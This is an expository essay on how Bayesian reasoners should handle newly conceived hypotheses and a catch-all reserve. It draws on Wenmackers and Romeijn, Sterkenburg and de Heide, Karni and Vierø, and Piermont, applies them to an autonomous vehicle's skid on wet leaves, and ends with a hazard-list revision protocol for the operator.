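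The catch-all still lacks a likelihood, but this matters less than before. Whatever y is, the probability of worn brakes lies between 0.11 and 0.25, so new brakes alone won't make the vehicle fit to return. The investigators have also learned that the old catch-all's likelihood must have been at least 0.36, because leaves made up 40 per cent of it and gave the stop a probability of 0.9.

The rule does not determine how much to move. With 0.004 instead of 0.04, worn brakes would have kept 75 per cent among the named causes. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates where they exist, and a bus company's records of autumn skids might supply one here.

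### Evidence that came before the hypothesis

In the table, a stopping distance counts as evidence for leaves, even though the investigators measured it before they thought of leaves. This is hard to justify because a Bayesian who has already updated on a measurement can't update on it again. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The three versions of Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal treat old evidence differently.

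The vocal version keeps symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood. When investigators add a new hypothesis, they give it a prior as if it had been there from the start, then redo the calculation with all the old evidence. The table shows this calculation with numbers in place of some of the symbols.

In the silent version, which conditions everything on the current list, the investigators choose the new hypothesis's present probability directly and scale down the others. For example, they could give leaves 0.5, which would reduce worn brakes to 0.49 and overloading to 0.01. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that with this much freedom, the old evidence may have no effect. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that asking the investigators to choose a prior instead would not restrict them, because they can reach any present probability by picking a suitable prior.

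Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid, in which people reason silently until a new hypothesis arrives and then do the vocal calculation. Their food inspector uses it when she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. If she gives contaminated strips the same prior as a careless kitchen, the dishes she has already tested make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

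A common objection is that this counts the evidence twice, once in suggesting the hypothesis and again in confirming it. The objection is weak if somebody measures friction on wet leaves elsewhere and gets 0.2, because the prediction of 7.9 metres then does not depend on the accident. It is much stronger against an explanation such as "a patch of grease, at that corner, with a friction of exactly 0.2".

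### Convergence on the truth

Explanations made to fit the data also cause a mathematical problem. If an ordinary Bayesian's list includes the true hypothesis, her predictions are guaranteed, with probability 1, to approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that open-minded Bayesians keep this guarantee if they add only finitely many hypotheses, but can lose it if they keep adding new ones without end. This can happen even if the true hypothesis has been on the list for a long time.

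The counterexample for the hybrid version involves a fair coin. The true hypothesis, that each toss has a probability of one half, is already on the list. Every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis that fits all the tosses so far perfectly and makes a biased prediction about the next one. After 20 tosses, the true hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of about 1 in a million, while the new one gives it a probability of 1. A prior of one in a million is then enough to make the new hypothesis about as probable as the true one. Later tosses count against it, but by then someone has proposed another, so the predictions never settle at one half. The priors can halve each time, so the catch-all never runs out of probability, and the new hypotheses need only come at longer and longer intervals.

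Sterkenburg and de Heide argue that late hypotheses risk getting too much probability, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that they would get too little from a shrinking catch-all.

Their repair, which they call forward-looking, keeps the limited supply of prior probability but changes how a new hypothesis is scored on old data. The hypothesis is treated as if it had given everything observed before its arrival the same probability that the agent's own predictions did. The old evidence therefore neither helps nor hurts it, and its probability on arrival equals its prior. Any further support has to come from new data. They prove that, under this rule, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge on the true ones. They leave open whether the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

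Applied to the October accident, the repair gives leaves 0.04 out of 0.94, or about 4 per cent of the probability among named causes, while worn brakes keep 93 per cent. Because 93 per cent is above the operator's threshold of 90 per cent, the vehicle would get new brakes and go back onto the leaves, where long-run convergence would not protect the next person standing at 6 metres.

Fresh evidence corrects this quickly. Suppose the operator fits new brakes, loads the vehicle normally and repeats the stop on the same leaves with nobody near. The probability of another stop of about 7.9 metres is, say, 0.9 if leaves caused the accident and 0.01 if brakes or load did. One such result raises the probability that leaves were the cause from 4 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it above 99. A sensible policy is for investigators to count old evidence in favour of a new cause only if they can derive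 the cause's prediction independently of the accident. Any other new cause should start at its prior, and the vehicle should stay off the street until someone has tested that cause.

### Whether the old ratios should stay fixed

Economists have a similar rule. In ordinary updating, evidence rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) studies what happens when a possibility is added, as when Europeans discovered syphilis. Under its axioms, the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, which keeps their ratios the same. In this early model, people always believe their list is complete, so there is no catch-all. If investigators had given worn brakes a probability of two thirds and overloading one third, and now gave leaves 0.04, the first two would fall to 0.64 and 0.32.

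A problem with the rule is that a discovery can be informative about more than the thing discovered. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, imagine someone who is fairly sure he understands a situation, sees another person behaving oddly, and concludes that the other person is irrational. Then he becomes aware of a fact he had never considered. All he learns from this is that his own understanding was incomplete, but he now thinks it more likely that the other person had good reasons.

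The investigators could be in the same position. If the team that overlooked the leaves also wrote the brake maintenance schedule, the oversight is some evidence that they wrote the schedule carelessly too. Worn brakes then become more probable relative to overloading, perhaps 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

In Halpern and Piermont's model, people use placeholders for things they suspect they are missing but cannot name. Someone who becomes aware of a new fact drops the scenarios in which there was nothing left to discover and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Anything that tends to go with an incomplete list therefore becomes more probable. This can increase or decrease the person's overall uncertainty.

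In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) works out when the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. A patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests exclude one of them. The news doesn't count against any part of A or B, so A should stay twice as probable as B, and C should not become more probable relative to either. If the patient divides C's original 1/4 evenly between the variants, the new probabilities of A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

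Piermont shows, however, that when a discovery adds a whole new dimension and the evidence concerns only that dimension, Bayesian principles allow almost any change in the old probabilities, as long as whatever was impossible stays impossible. Leaves are a discovery of this kind. Each of the 6,561 combinations that the engineers' program checked can now occur with or without leaves, which makes 13,122, and the old results don't determine how the vehicle behaves in the half with leaves. If the engineers had only missed a type of road surface, they would have had to add some combinations, but the results for the other surfaces would have stood.

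Keeping the ratios fixed is still a reasonable default. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism as a universal rule but keeps it as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs, because it makes the smallest change that a new possibility requires. The investigators could likewise keep the 2 to 1 ratio unless someone can explain why the discovery is more relevant to the brakes than to the load.

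### Discoveries as evidence about the search

None of these rules specifies what the two engineers should do with the reserve. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, supports the engineer who wants to raise it. Discovering one plausible alternative is no reason to think there are no others. It may even be a reason to raise the probability of the catch-all, because it is further evidence that people miss things. He thinks even those who trust today's theories might agree that early scientists should have reacted this way.

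Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, allow for both reactions. In this later model, people know they may be missing something, and a discovery can shrink their sense of ignorance, enlarge it or leave it unchanged. When explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. The discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA settled some questions but raised so many others that scientists' ignorance seemed greater than before.

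Both engineers can be right because they are talking about different probabilities. Moving 0.04 from the catch-all to leaves lowers the catch-all's prior in this inquiry from 0.1 to 0.06. But the operator chose 0.1 because one of its ten earlier inquiries began without the true cause on the list. If this inquiry confirms that leaves were to blame, the count becomes two in eleven, and the next inquiry should start with a catch-all of about 0.18.

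The same distinction applies to the list of road conditions. Suppose the operator expects that its search missed five conditions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning up during the first year. The table shows how many conditions the operator should expect to be missing from the list at the end of that year, after it has added any that turned up.

| What the operator believed about the search | After no surprises | After one surprise |
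|---|---|---|
| It missed exactly five conditions | 5 | 4 |
| Searches like this miss five on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Such searches miss either one or nine on average, with equal probability | 3.1 | 6.7 |

In the top row, finding one omitted condition leaves one fewer to find, as with regions on a map. The middle row assumes that omissions occur independently around a known average (a Poisson distribution). The number found then gives no information about the number left, and the estimate falls to 4.5 only because a year has passed in which each condition could have come to light. In the bottom row, exactly one surprise is about four times as probable after a careless search as after a careful one. The surprise therefore raises the probability of a careless search from 50 to 80 per cent, which increases the estimate by more than removing one condition reduces it.

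Hazard lists for new kinds of vehicle belong in the bottom row, because nobody knows how good the search was until surprises begin to occur. A mature list with a long record is closer to the middle row. The encounter rate will usually rise by less than the number of missing conditions, because the most common conditions tend to turn up first.

Adding leaves to the list moves their risk from the reserve to the known risk without making the street any safer. The risk remains until the vehicle slows down for leaves or stops using that street, just as rockets became safer only when engineers removed the causes of failures.

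### What to do after each surprise

The operator should settle its response before the first surprise, because afterwards somebody will always have a reason to treat the latest one as an exception. Each time, it should record:

- the date, the street, the hours driven since the last surprise, and what the vehicle measured;
- whether anyone on the team had considered the condition and dismissed it, and who outside the team already knew about it;
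- which step of the search ought to have found it;
- whether it acted through speed, braking delay, deceleration, detection distance or something else, and whether that quantity stayed within a proved limit;
- who proposed the explanation, and whether they could derive its prediction without using the data from the incident.

The kind of surprise then determines what happens to the encounter rate r and to q, the probability of harm per encounter.

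| Surprise | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for a listed condition | First rain after a dry month | Correct the value and widen the margins on similar entries, but leave r and q alone |
| New value of a known attribute | A steel plate over roadworks, under "road type" | Look for other missing values of that attribute, and raise r slightly |
| New attribute, effect within a proved limit | Sawdust with a friction of 0.3, where the proof covers 0.2 | Raise r, but leave q alone |
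| New attribute, effect outside the limits | Wet leaves, under the original proof | Raise r and q, and recheck every combination |
| Harm of a kind the analysis does not contain | The vehicle blocks an ambulance | Withdraw the claim and analyse the new hazard |

A new attribute should raise r more than a new value does because, as Piermont's result suggests, it can alter the outcome in every combination the engineers have checked. It also gives them reason to doubt the log. The log had no field for leaves, so they could not use it to count leaves as a new type.

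Old camera images can help the operator decide how much to raise r. If they show that the vehicles drove on wet leaves in one hour in 2,000 without anyone noticing, the stated r of 0.0015 was too low by 0.0005. Wet leaves are now on the list, so they no longer belong in r. But the operator has learned that an attribute that common can be missing from its log, and until it has better evidence it should allow for another one, which brings r to 0.002.

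A year without surprises is evidence for lowering the reserve, as the middle column of the earlier table shows, but only if the fleet drove in all seasons and someone was looking for surprises in a way that could have found them.

If the operator claimed that its list contained every relevant condition, a single relevant omission refutes the claim, and the operator should withdraw it at once. The longer claim allows for some surprises, so those don't refute it. At 1.5 encounters per 1,000 hours, the operator should expect three in 2,000 hours, and the chance of seven or more is only about 3 per cent. The assumption about harm can become doubtful after even fewer encounters. If at most one encounter in 100 ends in injury, the chance of any injury in the first three is at most about 3 per cent. After either result, the operator should withdraw its figure and run the fleet more slowly, or not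 at all, until it can defend a new one.

The operator should do the same after any new attribute whose effect falls outside the proved limits, however few surprises there have been, because the figure for r came from a log that could not record such a condition. To reinstate the claim, the operator has to add the attribute to the list and also change how it searches. It can test the new search procedure by giving it to people who have not heard about the recent surprises. If they also miss the leaves, the search has not improved and the higher reserve should stay.
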